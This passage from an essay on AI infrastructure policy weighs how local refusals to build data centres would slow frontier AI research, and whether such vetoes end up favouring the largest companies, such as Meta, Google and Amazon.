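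If labour stayed the same, losing 2% of research computing would slow progress by about 0.9%, and losing half would slow it by about 27%. The real losses could be larger, because AI agents, which also run on chips, now do part of the labour. Even so, to slow frontier AI noticeably, towns would have to keep a large share of all new capacity, not just the largest sites, from being built anywhere.

### Do local vetoes help the biggest companies?

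Critics can argue that refusals protect companies that already have capacity. Four Ohio communities now ban data centres above a certain size, but the bans don't affect Meta's one-gigawatt Prometheus project in New Albany, Ohio, which is 40 times that size. Each refusal also makes existing space scarcer. CBRE found only 1.4% of space vacant, and tenants had already leased 80.4% of what was under construction. Large companies can hold land in several places and pay for transformers in advance. Latitude Media (2026) reports that delays hurt smaller and newer developers most. People who dislike the concentration of power in a few AI companies could therefore make it worse by voting against data centres.

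Residents can reply that the large companies lose these fights too. Besides Google's withdrawal in Indiana, developers dropped a $1 billion Michigan project that a local official linked to Meta. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed all four council members who had approved an Amazon data centre, and a court later ruled its permit illegal. Existing buildings give these companies a head start, but they want far more capacity than they have, so they still need new sites.

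A town has no duty to supply a start-up with water. If scarce computing capacity gives a few companies too much power, competition authorities can require them to rent some of it out, which a planning board cannot do. People who want frontier developers to stop together may see an advantage in having fewer of them, because a joint refusal is more likely to hold among three developers than among five. But those three would also be richer and harder to regulate, so anyone who welcomes that outcome is relying on a national government to control them.
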